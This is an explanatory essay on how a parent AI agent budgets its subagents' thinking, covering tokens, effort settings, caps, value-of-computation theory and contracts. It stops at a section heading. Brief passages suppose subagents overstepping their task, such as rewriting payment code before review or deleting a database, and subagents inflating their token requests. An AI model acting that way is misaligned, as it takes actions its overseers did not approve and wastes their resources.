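# How an agent should budget the thinking of the subagents it creates

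## What it means to budget a subagent's thinking

An AI agent that faces a large task can create other agents and give each of them part of the work. The agent that creates the others and is responsible for the result is the parent. Each agent that does part of the work and reports back is a subagent, or delegate. A subagent's thinking budget is the limit the parent puts on how much computation the subagent uses. The parent can set this limit in tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes), time or money, or by choosing an effort setting or model size. Long before language models existed, AI researchers studied similar problems as metareasoning, which is reasoning about which reasoning to do and when to stop.

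Suppose an online shop occasionally charges a customer twice, and its owner asks a coding agent to find out why. The agent needs a list of all the files that handle payments and an explanation for a fault that appears once in several thousand orders, so it creates one subagent for each task. The file search is long but requires little reasoning, and a small, fast model can probably do it. Finding the bug may depend on noticing that two requests sometimes arrive in the wrong order, which requires thinking about several parts of the program at once. The agent has to decide which model each subagent should run on and after how many tokens it should stop.

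OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the company's coding agent Codex, includes an example that divides the work in much this way. A code explorer runs on a fast model at medium effort, while a reviewer that looks for errors and security risks runs on a different model at high effort. This seems sensible, but it is an illustration without measurements. It also requires knowing beforehand which task is harder, and in a badly organised codebase that could be the explorer's file search.

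### Agents, tokens and effort

A language model predicts text one token at a time. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats, so a 200-token answer takes 200 passes through the model. Each pass uses the model's weights, which are billions of numbers fixed during training. A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop with tools such as file search or a command line. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a cycle in which the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results and repeats.

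Reasoning tokens are text that a model generates to work through a problem before it answers, or between one action and the next. OpenAI says a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem. Users of its API cannot see these tokens but pay for them as output. The tokens also take up room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. A parent agent can therefore measure a subagent's thinking in tokens and calculate its price.

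An effort setting is a label, such as low, medium or high, sent to the model with the request. Through training, the model has learned to behave differently at each level. According to Anthropic, effort affects how much the model reasons, how many files it reads, how much it verifies and how far it goes before checking in with the user. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as a behavioural signal, not a strict token budget. At low effort the model still thinks about sufficiently hard problems, but less than it would at higher effort.

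A hard cap is much cruder, because it cuts the output off at a fixed number of tokens. OpenAI warns that this can happen before any visible answer, so the user pays for reasoning and receives nothing. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a softer arrangement, in which the model sees a running countdown of its remaining tokens and paces itself. The choice matters to the parent in the shop because a bug hunter that hits a hard cap in mid-thought may return nothing, while one with a countdown may still return a list of suspected bugs.

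To create a subagent, the parent writes a brief and starts a separate session. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), where agents write machine-checkable proofs, the parent fixes the subagent's role, its instructions and background notes, its files and its model tier. The subagent cannot see the parent's conversation. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SearchSwarm*, write the same arrangement down formally for agents that do research on the web. A subagent's whole run is a sequence

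(b, t₀, a₀, o₀, t₁, a₁, o₁, …, r)

where b is the brief, each t is a thought, each a is an action, each o is what the subagent observes after acting, and r is its report. The parent receives r and nothing else.

When subagents return only their conclusions, the parent's context window stays free, which is a major reason to delegate. But the parent then cannot tell a well-supported conclusion from an invented one, so Lan and colleagues require subagents to cite a source for every important conclusion. They also found that subagents given only a bare instruction search aimlessly or re-investigate facts the parent has already confirmed. Giving those subagents a larger budget would mostly lead to more aimless searching.

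### What a parent can limit

Seven quantities come up repeatedly. Each leaves something unconstrained, so a parent agent trying to control the total usually needs more than one.

| Limit | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | How much text the subagent generates or reads | The price of each token |
| Time | How long the parent waits | How much a fast model writes in that time |
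| Money | The total bill | Whether it buys many cheap tokens or a few expensive ones |
| Effort setting | How thorough the subagent is | The total number of tokens |
| Model size | What the subagent knows, and the price per token | The number of tokens |
| Number of subagents | How many run, in total or at once | What each one spends |
| Depth of delegation | How many layers of subagents can form below the parent | How many subagents each layer holds |

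The number of layers of subagents tends to get less attention than it deserves. If every agent may create five others, one layer holds five subagents, but three layers hold 5 + 25 + 125 = 155. Capping how many run at once slows this growth but doesn't stop it, and OpenAI notes that deeper recursion still carries cost and predictability risks under such a cap.

A developer often sets some of these limits, and the parent chooses within them. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for programmers who build on its coding agent, distinguishes instructions from enforced caps. A written instruction to delegate less only steers the model, while the surrounding software enforces caps on depth, number and spending whatever the model decides. There is also a choice about what happens when a budget runs out. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), each subagent has a local budget and a total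 one, and when it exhausts them it pauses and tells the parent.

A limit on thinking is different from a limit on permissions. Permissions determine which files a subagent can change, which commands it can run, and whether it can reach the internet. In the Codex example, the medium-effort explorer and the high-effort reviewer both have read-only access. A small thinking budget can't replace that restriction, because a subagent can delete a customer database with one short command. A subagent can also reason at length without being able to change anything. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), a study of the source code of 13 coding agents, describes one, AutoCodeRover, whose search phase has eight tools, all for reading and searching.

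Limits on a subagent's permissions and limits on its computation affect each other. Permission to create further subagents is also permission to spend more computation. Rombaut found that Codex includes a tool with which the model can ask for wider access during a task, so a model that runs longer may make more of these requests.

### Subagents and successors

A successor is an agent that takes over the parent's future decisions instead of reporting back. A coding agent creates a subagent when it sends another agent to find bugs, but it creates a successor when it writes an improved version of itself, hands over the project and shuts down.

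Delegating to a subagent differs from handing over to a successor because the parent still decides what to do next. In *SearchSwarm*, the subagents gather evidence and test particular hypotheses, while the parent alone chooses which hypothesis to pursue, when to stop and which subagent to believe when reports conflict. Such a parent can discard a bad report and try again with a larger budget. An agent that hands over to a successor can't correct mistakes afterward, so it would have to decide beforehand how far to trust the new agent.

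Real cases can fall in between. A subagent that edits project files directly changes the project before the parent reads its report. A parent that accepts every report unread has in effect given up the decisions that depend on those reports, even if the system diagram shows the parent making them.

### Capability, predictability and safety

A parent's budget for a subagent has at least three aims: capability, predictability and safety. Capability is how well the subagent can do its task. Predictability is how well the parent can predict what the subagent will do, or how consistent its results are between runs. Safety means avoiding harm, such as destroyed data, leaked secrets or actions outside the task. These aims are often compatible, but any two of them can conflict.

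If the bug hunter can create its own subagents, it may cover more of the codebase, but the parent can no longer predict how many agents will run or what they will cost.

Giving a subagent more thinking effort can make it more capable but less safe. For example, higher effort makes a debugging subagent with permission to edit files more likely to find the bug. It also makes the subagent do more before checking in, so it might rewrite the payment code before anyone has reviewed its diagnosis. But longer reasoning could just as well lead it to notice the danger and stop, and only testing can show which effect is stronger.

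A hard cap makes a subagent's maximum usage certain, but it can be unsafe because it can stop the subagent halfway through a database change and leave the records inconsistent. With the advisory budgets that Anthropic describes, the model may occasionally overrun when stopping in the middle of an action would be more disruptive than finishing it. This makes usage less predictable but probably leaves the database in better shape.

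The usual tool for weighing such outcomes is expected utility. Each possible outcome gets a number, its utility, that measures how good it is. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability: EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), where a is the action and o runs over the outcomes. Under the theory, the agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose a cheap bug hunter costs $1 and succeeds half the time, and an expensive one costs $4 and succeeds 80% of the time. If finding the bug is worth $20, the cheap one has an expected utility of 0.5 × 20 − 1 = 9 and the expensive one 0.8 × 20 − 4 = 12, so the expensive one is better. If the bug is worth only $8, the expected utilities are 3 and 2.4, and the cheap one is better. The value of computation, the central quantity in the theory of metareasoning, applies this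 calculation to thinking itself.

Expected utility accounts for predictability only if someone has written the harm of running out of money into the utilities. A subagent that always costs $5 has the same average cost as one that costs $1 nine times out of ten and $41 the tenth time, but a parent with $20 left should care a great deal about the difference.

### Three senses of "weaker"

Much of the writing on delegation concerns subagents that are weaker than their parents, and the word covers three quite different things.

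A subagent can be weaker because it gets less computation. In *SearchSwarm*, the parent and its subagents are the same model, but the parent's context window holds 128,000 tokens and a subagent's holds only 64,000. A larger budget fixes this kind of weakness, at least up to a point.

A subagent can also be weaker because it runs on a less capable model, and then more budget may not help. Anthropic suggests a rough test for a failed task, which is to ask whether the model made too little effort or lacked knowledge. If it skipped a file or didn't run a test, it needs more effort. If it had the relevant context, clearly made enough effort and still got the answer wrong, the task needs a larger model. In Anthropic's own testing, its largest public model, Fable, finished jobs that the smaller Opus and Sonnet could not finish at any effort level. A subagent can also be stronger in one respect and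 weaker in the other. A large model at low effort has knowledge that a small model lacks, but it may have read the code far less carefully than a small model at high effort.

Lan and colleagues deliberately paired a strong parent with a weaker subagent to collect some of their training examples. They reasoned that unreliable reports would force the parent to check results more rigorously.

The remaining sense comes from logic. A proof system is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving theorems from them, and one system is weaker than another if the other proves everything it proves and more. For example, Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is weaker than ordinary set theory. Set theory proves that Peano arithmetic never leads to a contradiction, which Peano arithmetic, if it is consistent, cannot prove about itself. A program that accepts only proofs in Peano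 arithmetic could search forever without finding that proof, however fast its hardware. An agent that uses a strong proof system is not necessarily clever, since a simple program can check set-theoretic proofs line by line. This sense matters when a parent wants a guarantee, meaning a property of the whole system's behaviour that the parent can prove, or bound with a stated probability.

### What theory, experiment and observation can show

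A theorem about budgets applies to every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has tested. If the parent knows how the quality of each subagent's answer rises with time, it can calculate the best way to divide an hour between them. But a mathematical proof can't establish that a particular language model improves in the way the theorem assumes.

Experiments can test that if they change one thing at a time. *SearchSwarm* scored 68.1 on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, against 43.4 for the model it started from. It added both new training and delegation, so the comparison alone cannot show how much each contributed, let alone how a different subagent budget would have changed the score. Results may also become outdated quickly. Anthropic advises users to measure effort levels again on Sonnet 5.5, because a given level does not produce the same amount of thinking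 as it did on Sonnet 5.

Observing working systems shows which limits people build and what agents do under them, but it is a poor guide to causes. Rombaut cites an earlier study of coding agents by Majgaonkar and colleagues in which failed runs were 12 to 82% longer than successful ones. Hard problems plausibly produce both long runs and failures, and if so, a parent that cut its subagents off early would only shorten the failed runs. For a related reason, Rombaut declined to benchmark the 13 agents. Their scores would mix the effect of each agent's design with those of the model, the prompts and incidental settings, including iteration limits and cost caps.

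## Theory: what a subagent's thinking is worth to its parent

A subagent's report is valuable to its parent only if it can change what the parent does next. If the shop's coding agent is going to rewrite the payment code whatever the bug hunter finds, every token the bug hunter uses is wasted, even if its report is right. In the 1980s, metareasoning researchers used this idea to calculate whether a single agent should think longer before acting. Most of their results also apply to a parent that budgets a subagent's thinking, though a few depend on the same agent doing the thinking and setting the budget.

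### From Good to the value of computation

The mathematician I. J. Good distinguished type I rationality, which means following the axioms of probability and utility as if thinking took no time or effort, from type II rationality, which takes that time and effort into account. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, trace the distinction to Good's 1952 paper *Rational Decisions*. In 1968 Good proposed using the idea in chess programs, which have to decide which lines of play to search more deeply.

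Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, applied the idea to medicine, where delay can harm the patient. Horvitz separated the value of the decision a computation leads to from the loss from doing the computation, and called the change in the total the "net value of computation". By 1989 Horvitz and colleagues called it the "expected value of computation". Their example is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A mechanical ventilator could save her if her lungs are failing, but if they are not, it exposes her to a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. Above some probability of lung failure, the ventilator is the better choice. A computer can keep refining its estimate of that probability, but this helps only if the estimate might cross the threshold. If her lungs are failing, the delay also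 raises her risk of cardiac arrest.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same reasoning to the individual steps of a game-playing program's search, and in 1991 they gave the definition of the value of computation that later work uses. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) restates it as the expected improvement in the decision from doing a computation and continuing optimally afterwards, minus the cost of all the computing involved.

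The formula is simplest when the agent acts right after a single computation. Let b be the agent's current belief and U(b) the expected utility of the best action it could take on that belief. A computation c has a cost and leaves the agent with a new belief b′, which it can't know in advance. Then

VOC₁(c, b) = E[U(b′)] − U(b) − cost(c)

where E[U(b′)] is the average over all the beliefs that c could produce. The stopping rule follows from the definition. The agent does whichever computation has the highest value, and when none has a positive value it stops thinking and acts. For a parent, c might be "run a subagent on this question with 20,000 tokens", and the cost includes the tokens, the wait and the parent's own effort in reading the report.

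### What one report is worth

Suppose the parent in the shop has to choose between two repairs. Option A, a patch it knows well, is worth 10. Option B, a new payment library, is worth 18 if the library fits the shop's code and 4 if it doesn't, and the parent puts the probability of a fit at 1/4. The expected value of B is 18 × 1/4 + 4 × 3/4 = 7.5, so without further information the parent chooses A.

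The parent could first send a subagent to find out whether the library fits. Say the subagent is right with probability r, whichever is the case, and r is at least 1/2. If the parent follows the report, it does better than with A whenever the library fits and the subagent says so. This happens with probability r/4 and gains 18 − 10 = 8. It does worse whenever the subagent recommends a library that doesn't fit, which happens with probability 3(1 − r)/4 and loses 10 − 4 = 6. On average the parent gains

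8 × r/4 − 6 × 3(1 − r)/4 = 6.5r − 4.5.

When 6.5r − 4.5 is negative, the parent can ignore the report and choose A, so the report is worth max(0, 6.5r − 4.5) before subtracting its cost.

| Accuracy r | Probability of a fit after a favourable report | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.69 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 |

B becomes the better choice only when the probability of a fit exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. A favourable report from a subagent that is right 60% of the time raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.33. The parent has learned something about the library but still chooses A, so the report has no value. Even a perfect report is worth only 2, so the parent should never give up more than that for an answer to this question, however good the subagent.

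The zeros in the table assume that the parent ignores a weak report. A parent that does whatever the report recommends loses 0.6 on average at r = 0.6. Classical theory rules out such losses because it assumes that an agent can always disregard a computation's result. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) reports that this assumption fails for language-model agents. A plausible reason is that a report in the parent's context window influences everything the parent writes afterwards, whether or not the parent decides to rely on it.

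### Why a small budget can be a pure loss

Accuracy usually depends on the budget. Suppose the subagent starts by guessing, with r = 0.5, and every 10,000 tokens halve its error rate, so that it reaches 0.75 after 10,000 tokens and 0.875 after 20,000. A curve like this is called a performance profile. The first tokens improve accuracy the most, but the report has no value to the parent until accuracy passes 0.69, which takes about 7,000 tokens.

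At a price of 0.3 per 10,000 tokens, a parent that grants only 5,000 tokens pays 0.15 and gets nothing. The best budget for this question is about 29,000 tokens, which leaves the parent roughly 0.7 better off. As the price rises, the best budget shrinks, but only to about 19,000 tokens. Once the price passes about 0.59 per 10,000, the parent does best not to ask at all.

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general result of this kind in 1984. They showed that under certain conditions the marginal value of a small amount of information is zero. Chade and Schlee (2001) restate the result and examine its conditions in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*. Since costless information never hurts in their model, any useful information must then have increasing returns over some range. They conclude that demand for information jumps as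 its price changes and that nobody buys small quantities, as the library example shows on a small scale.

The result holds only if a faint signal wouldn't change the decision-maker's choice. If A were worth 7.5, the same as B, the parent would have no reason to prefer either, and even slight evidence would help it choose. The report would then be worth 5.25r − 2.625, which is positive whenever the subagent does better than guessing. So a small budget can make sense when the parent is nearly indifferent.

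The result also requires that a little information changes beliefs only slightly. Chade and Schlee construct a case in which a small investment occasionally produces conclusive evidence, so beliefs can jump. Suppose the subagent tries to build a working demonstration instead of estimating whether the library fits. The attempt succeeds with probability θ if the library fits and never succeeds otherwise. The parent switches to B only when it sees the demonstration, so the attempt is worth 8 × θ/4 = 2θ. Even at θ = 0.05, the attempt is worth 0.1, whereas an opinion that moves the parent's belief by 5 percentage points is worth nothing.

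*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) generalises this contrast, measuring information by how far it is expected to move beliefs. The marginal value of information at zero is strictly positive if the decision-maker receives the most useful information of a given amount, but almost always zero if it receives the least useful. A parent with a small token budget therefore gains a lot from specifying in the brief which findings would change its decision. For example, "try to reproduce the double charge" is probably a better task than "assess the likely causes".

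### Sequences of computations

A parent rarely has to settle on one report in advance. It can commission one, read it, and then decide whether to commission another. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, describe this situation as a metalevel Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is a model of an agent that moves between states of the world by acting and collects rewards on the way. In the metalevel version the states are the agent's beliefs and the actions are computations, along with one special action, which is to stop. Each computation costs c and moves the agent to a new belief. When the agent stops, it receives the expected utility of the best option according to its current belief. The value of a policy π, meaning a rule for what to do in each state, is

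V = E[−cN + max μᵢ]

where N is the number of computations done before stopping and μᵢ is the expected utility of option i at that point.

Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. In the library example, perfect information is worth 2, so if c is 0.1 per report, the best policy uses at most 20 reports on average. This limit is useful because the parent can calculate it without knowing anything about the subagents.

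The ceiling applies only to the average, so a single run can exceed it. In one example from Hay and colleagues, one option succeeds half the time, and the other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the uncertain option as often as it likes, but each simulation reduces its payoff by a fixed amount. If that amount is small enough, the best policy is to continue as long as the numbers of successes and failures differ by at most one. Alternating results can therefore make a run any length, though the probability falls exponentially as the run gets longer. A parent that needs predictable spending would have to impose a hard cap, which would occasionally cut off a run worth continuing. Hay and colleagues note that a budget fits into the model if the state also records how much the agent has spent.

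They also show that an agent can't rank questions by how much each is worth investigating on its own and then work down the list. Suppose one option is worth either −1.5 or 1.5 and another is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability in each case. Learning the true value of either subtracts 0.2 from the agent's total. If the agent has a safe fallback worth 0, it does better to check the first option first, for an expected net gain of 0.05 against 0.0125. If the fallback is worth 1, it does better to check the second option first, for a gain of 0.20 against 0.1375. The best order changes even though only the fallback is different. So a parent that budgets its subagents one at a time, without considering its fallback, can send them to investigate the wrong question.

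### Looking only one step ahead

Solving a metalevel decision process exactly usually takes far too much computation, because the agent has to consider every sequence of results it might see. The usual shortcut is the myopic approximation, which values each computation as if it were the last. The agent keeps thinking as long as some computation has a positive myopic value (VOC₁).

In the library example, a report with r = 0.65 is worth nothing by itself, so a myopic parent never asks for one. But two favourable reports, if their errors are independent, raise the probability of a fit to 0.53, which is enough to make B the better choice. The pair is worth about 0.29. If each report reduces that value by 0.1, and the parent commissions the second only when the first is favourable, the average reduction is about 0.14, so the myopic parent forgoes a net gain of 0.15. Independence is a strong assumption,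 since two runs of the same model on the same files may well make the same mistake. If they always did, the second report would add nothing.

Callaway and colleagues give a similar example of an official deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Failing to evacuate a city that the tornado then hits does great harm, so a single reassuring simulation may not justify leaving people there, but two or more could. Callaway and colleagues note that the myopic policy is optimal when each computation improves the decision less than the one before it. Otherwise it deliberates too little. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the myopic policy computes, the optimal policy does too. A parent can therefore trust a myopic calculation in favour of another report, but should be more suspicious of one in favour of stopping.

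How much this matters depends on how heavily thinking is penalized. Callaway and colleagues tested a learned alternative to the myopic policy on a simple prediction task with at most 29 observations. The learned policy combines the myopic value of information with the value of perfect information, since the true value lies between them. Wherever the optimal policy made more than one observation, the learned policy did between 7% and 36% better than the myopic one. When the penalty for each observation was high, though, the myopic estimate alone predicted the true value perfectly. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), called the single-step assumption untenable in general but still used it in an Othello program. Their program soundly beat a standard search program with the same evaluation function while examining significantly fewer positions.

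### The cost of deciding how much to think

Calculating the best budget for a subagent itself takes computation. The parent could also calculate how much computation to use on that, and so on without end. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, describes this as a problem of levels, where an agent can be optimal at one level only by using a lot of computation at the level above. If the reasoner is good, perfect metareasoning is likely to do worse than none, because it reaches the same answer with more computation. Some metareasoning can still do better than either extreme. Sezener compares this to training a neural network, where many quick, rough adjustments often work better than a few perfectly calculated ones.

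In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian criticise type II rationality on much the same grounds, and add that choosing the best deliberation is often harder than solving the original problem. They propose bounded optimality instead, which means optimising the agent's whole program in advance rather than each decision as it comes.

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, take a more modest approach. They divide the total time for a problem into the time spent executing a solution (tₑ), the time spent on metareasoning about how to solve it (tₘ), and the time spent working out the best split between them (tₘₘ):

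t = tₑ + tₘ + tₘₘ

The regress would normally begin with the last term. Horvitz and Breese stop it by solving the optimisation beforehand for common types of problem, so the agent only has to put a few numbers into a formula, which takes a small and constant amount of time.

In their simplest model, the agent decides only when to stop. The quality of its result after tₑ seconds is 1 − e^(−k·tₑ), where 1 is perfect and k measures how fast the agent improves its result. Each second of delay reduces the result's value by c, so the best stopping time is ln(k/c)/k. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, this is 9.16 seconds, and the net value is 0.23. Doubling c reduces the best time to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02. If c is equal to or greater than k, the agent shouldn't think at all.

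In their fuller model, metareasoning can speed up execution. This fits delegation well, because the parent's planning is the metareasoning, the subagent's work is the execution, and a better brief makes the subagent faster. Suppose a subagent's speed k is 0.1 per minute with a bare instruction and rises by 0.05 for every minute the parent spends on the brief. The parent wants a result of quality 0.9. Without planning, the subagent needs 23 minutes. The total time is shortest, at about half that, when the parent plans for 4.8 minutes and the subagent then works for 6.8. In general, the parent should keep planning until another minute of planning would save only a minute of execution.

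The best planning time depends heavily on the numbers. If the subagent already works at a speed of 0.4, as it might on a routine file search, the best planning time is zero. If the parent's minutes cost five times as much as the subagent's because the parent runs on a larger model, the best planning time is only about one minute. But if one brief serves four equally priced subagents and the aim is to minimize total computation, it rises to almost 12 minutes.

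No one has measured a curve of this shape for briefs written by a language model, so the minutes are only illustrative. There is some evidence that planning helps in general. Lan and colleagues' poorly briefed subagents searched aimlessly, and in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), an agent that explicitly reasons about which work is worth doing beat direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, across four benchmarks and three frontier models. That agent also kept improving at budgets where direct control often stopped improving. Part of its gain may come from extra computation, though, because it used more of the budget that both had.

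### When the thinker doesn't pay

An agent has some experience of how much its own thinking helps, but a parent has to estimate this for its subagent, and a wrong estimate leads to worse decisions. Suppose the parent in the library example doesn't know whether its subagent's accuracy is 0.9 or 0.6 and considers both equally likely. It has to treat the report as 75% reliable, which makes the report worth 0.375. If it knew the accuracy, it would use the report at 0.9 and ignore it at 0.6, for an average value of (1.35 + 0)/2 = 0.675. Knowing the subagent's accuracy is therefore worth 0.30 on this decision. That could justify testing the subagent on a question with a known answer, especially if the parent will use it again.

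The parent could also ask the subagent how confident it is. In *Rational Decisions*, Good suggested a method for encouraging people to estimate probabilities accurately. A standard method of this kind scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so they maximise their expected score by stating the probability they believe. Scoring a subagent this way rewards it for reporting its confidence honestly, but not for limiting how much it thinks.

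A subagent whose reward depends only on quality has a reason to ask for too many tokens. In the example, more tokens always make the report more accurate, so it would never choose to stop. When every 10,000 tokens lowers the parent's payoff by 0.3, the parent's best budget is about 29,000 tokens. With 80,000 tokens, the subagent is right 99.8% of the time, but the parent's payoff is 0.41 lower than if it had never asked.

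Economists study such conflicts as principal–agent problems, in which a principal delegates work to an agent whose interests or information differ from its own. The agent's incentives depend on who pays for the work. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), an agent secretly chooses which model to use and how many tokens to spend. If the agent bears the cost itself, it has an incentive to think too little. The paper derives the best linear contract for the principal, under which payment rises in proportion to the result. It also fits its economic model to a mathematics benchmark and a general-knowledge benchmark, and reports that simulated principals and agents learning by trial and error settled on strategies consistent with the theory. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), a user instead pays a model provider according to the number of output tokens the provider reports, which gives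 the provider a reason to report too many.

A request for a budget is different again, because the subagent makes it before doing the work. If there is no penalty for larger requests, a subagent that cares only about quality will request the largest budget available whether its task is easy or hard, so the parent learns nothing by asking. The usual remedy in contract theory is to penalize larger requests. If the subagent's reward is the value of the report to the parent minus the price of the tokens, it will ask for 29,000 tokens, as the parent would want.

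These models apply only partly to a parent and the subagents it creates. The hidden choices in *Contracting for LLM Delegation* are mostly visible here, since the parent or its software selects the model and can count the tokens. But the parent still can't observe how hard the task was or whether the subagent used its tokens well. The paper's model fits better when a parent hires an agent that another company runs. Payment is also hard to apply to a subagent that stops existing once it has reported. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it, so designers should measure the response rather than assume it. For a subagent, the "payment" would have to be a reward during training or a statement in the brief that affects its behaviour.

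If a subagent fully shares its parent's goal, including the wish to save tokens, there is no conflict for a contract to resolve. But a subagent can have a different goal even if it runs on the same model as its parent, for example when the brief asks for the cause of the double charges and doesn't mention saving tokens. Training that rewards only correct answers would have a similar effect. A subagent can therefore ask for too many tokens without intending to deceive.

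A subagent can also ask for the wrong amount of thinking because it has misjudged the task. Incentives don't correct honest mistakes, although a record of what similar tasks needed might. *Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes contracts that automatically terminate an agent when it exceeds its budget, partly because token use is random and observable only after the fact. This limits overuse, but the parent still has to estimate how much thinking the task is worth.

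Even a perfectly cooperative subagent doesn't know what else the parent could do with the tokens. If the bug hunter is unaware that three other subagents are waiting, it will undervalue the tokens. The parent can fix this without a contract by setting a threshold in the brief, for example that another 10,000 tokens must be worth at least 0.3. *PORA* (2026) applies a similar idea to a single agent, using a controller that predicts how much a longer reasoning allowance would improve the final result and weighs this against learned values for the remaining budget. When the training targets were shuffled across situations, success on coding tasks fell by 7.9 points, so the controller depended on knowing where extra reasoning helps. A parent that sets a threshold leaves the subagent, which has seen more of the task, to judge whether more reasoning would meet it.

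## Theory: dividing time among several subagents

A parent can tell its subagents to stop once another 10,000 tokens would be worth less than some threshold, such as 0.3. If it has a fixed total of tokens to divide among them, it should set the threshold to the value the same 10,000 tokens would add to another subagent's work. The parent can calculate this from the subagents' performance profiles, which are curves of expected answer quality against time.

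Most of the theory concerns processing time on a single machine, but it applies to any budget that subagents share, such as tokens or money. If each subagent runs on its own machine and the parent cares only about elapsed time, it doesn't need to divide the time, because each subagent can have the full ten minutes.

### Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

Dean and Boddy's *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988) coined the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that returns some answer whenever it stops, and a better one the longer it runs. Their example is a robot beside a conveyor belt. Objects come into view at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each one before it reaches the end of the belt. Analysing an image for longer makes a correct classification more likely, but leaves less time for the next object. A program that always needs the same amount of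 time returns no answer when objects arrive too close together, and can't use the extra time when they are far apart.

Horvitz had proposed much the same idea for medicine a year earlier, and criticized computer scientists for usually treating a solution as either complete or worthless. Horvitz also showed that which of two methods is better can depend on how urgent the decision is. One method estimates a probability by random sampling, which is slow but eventually precise. The other leaves out the less important parts of the medical model and gives a rough estimate sooner. Sampling is worth the wait for a stable patient, but the rough estimate is better if the patient's oxygen level starts to fall.

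The same applies when a parent chooses a model for a subagent. Suppose a small model's answer is worth 50(1 − e^(−t)) after t minutes and a large model's is worth 90(1 − e^(−0.2t)). If each minute subtracts 1 from that value, the large model is better. Its net value peaks at 71 after about 14 minutes, while the small model's peaks at 45 after about 4. If each minute subtracts 10, the small model is better, with a peak of 24 compared with 11.

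### Equal marginal gains

Suppose the shop's owner gives the coding agent two separate tasks, listing payment files for an auditor and explaining the double charges. After t minutes, the file search is worth 100(1 − e^(−t)) and the bug hunt is worth 60(1 − e^(−0.2t)). The parent has 10 minutes of computing time to divide between them.

Let t₁ be the time for the file search and t₂ the time for the bug hunt. If a little more time would add more to one result than to the other, the parent can raise the total by moving time across. At the best split no such move helps, so the marginal gains are equal:

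100e^(−t₁) = 12e^(−0.2t₂)

The 12 is 60 × 0.2, the rate at which the bug hunt gains value at the start. Taking logarithms gives t₁ − 0.2t₂ = ln(100/12), or about 2.12. Since t₁ + t₂ = 10, the file search should get about 3.4 minutes and the bug hunt 6.6. The total value is 140.6, compared with 137.3 for equal shares. When those times run out, both subagents are gaining about 3.2 a minute, which is the threshold the parent could write into their briefs.

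The file search gains more than 12 a minute for its first 2.12 minutes. If the parent has less than 2.12 minutes in total, the bug hunt should get none of it. Of each additional minute, 50 seconds should go to the bug hunt and 10 to the file search.

| Total minutes | File search | Bug hunt | Total value | Value with equal shares | Marginal value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 86.5 | 74.1 | 13.5 |
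| 5 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 115.4 | 115.4 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 140.6 | 137.3 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 5.1 | 14.9 | 156.3 | 151.9 | 0.6 |

With more subagents, the marginal gain should be the same for all those that get time, and no higher for those that get none. Dean and Boddy's procedure approximates this split without solving equations. It cuts the time into short slices and gives each slice to whichever task is improving fastest. With short enough slices, the result can be as close to the best split as desired.

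Deadlines complicate this. Suppose the owner needs the explanation after 5 minutes and the file list after 10. A parent that always works on whatever is improving fastest spends 2.6 of the first 5 minutes on the file search, although the search gets all of the next 5 minutes anyway, and the total value is 122.8. Dean and Boddy therefore fill in the schedule backwards from the last deadline. The final 5 minutes can only go to the file search. Another minute of searching would then add less than 1 to the total value, so the first 5 minutes all go to the bug hunt, and the total rises to 137.3.

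### When the gains don't diminish

The rule works only if each profile is concave, meaning that each extra minute adds no more than the one before. The library report's profile is not concave, because the report is worth nothing until the subagent has used about 7,000 tokens. Suppose a parent has two such questions and 10,000 tokens. If it gives each subagent 5,000, their marginal gains are equal because both are zero, but the total value is also zero. Giving all 10,000 to one subagent yields a total value of 0.375.

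Dean and Boddy separately treat the extreme case in which a task yields nothing until it is finished and nothing more afterwards. Suppose a parent has 10 minutes for three such tasks. One takes 6 minutes and is worth 66, and the other two take 5 minutes each and are worth 50 each. The 6-minute task offers the most value per minute, but choosing it leaves 4 minutes, too few to finish another. The parent would then get 66, whereas the two 5-minute tasks together are worth 100.

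A parent with only a few subagents can handle such cases by comparing whole allocations. It makes a table of the best value it can get from each total budget with one subagent, then with two, and so on. For five subagents and a budget divided into 100 steps, this takes about 20,000 comparisons, which a computer finishes almost instantly. Getting the profiles is much harder than this calculation.

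### Contract and interruptible algorithms

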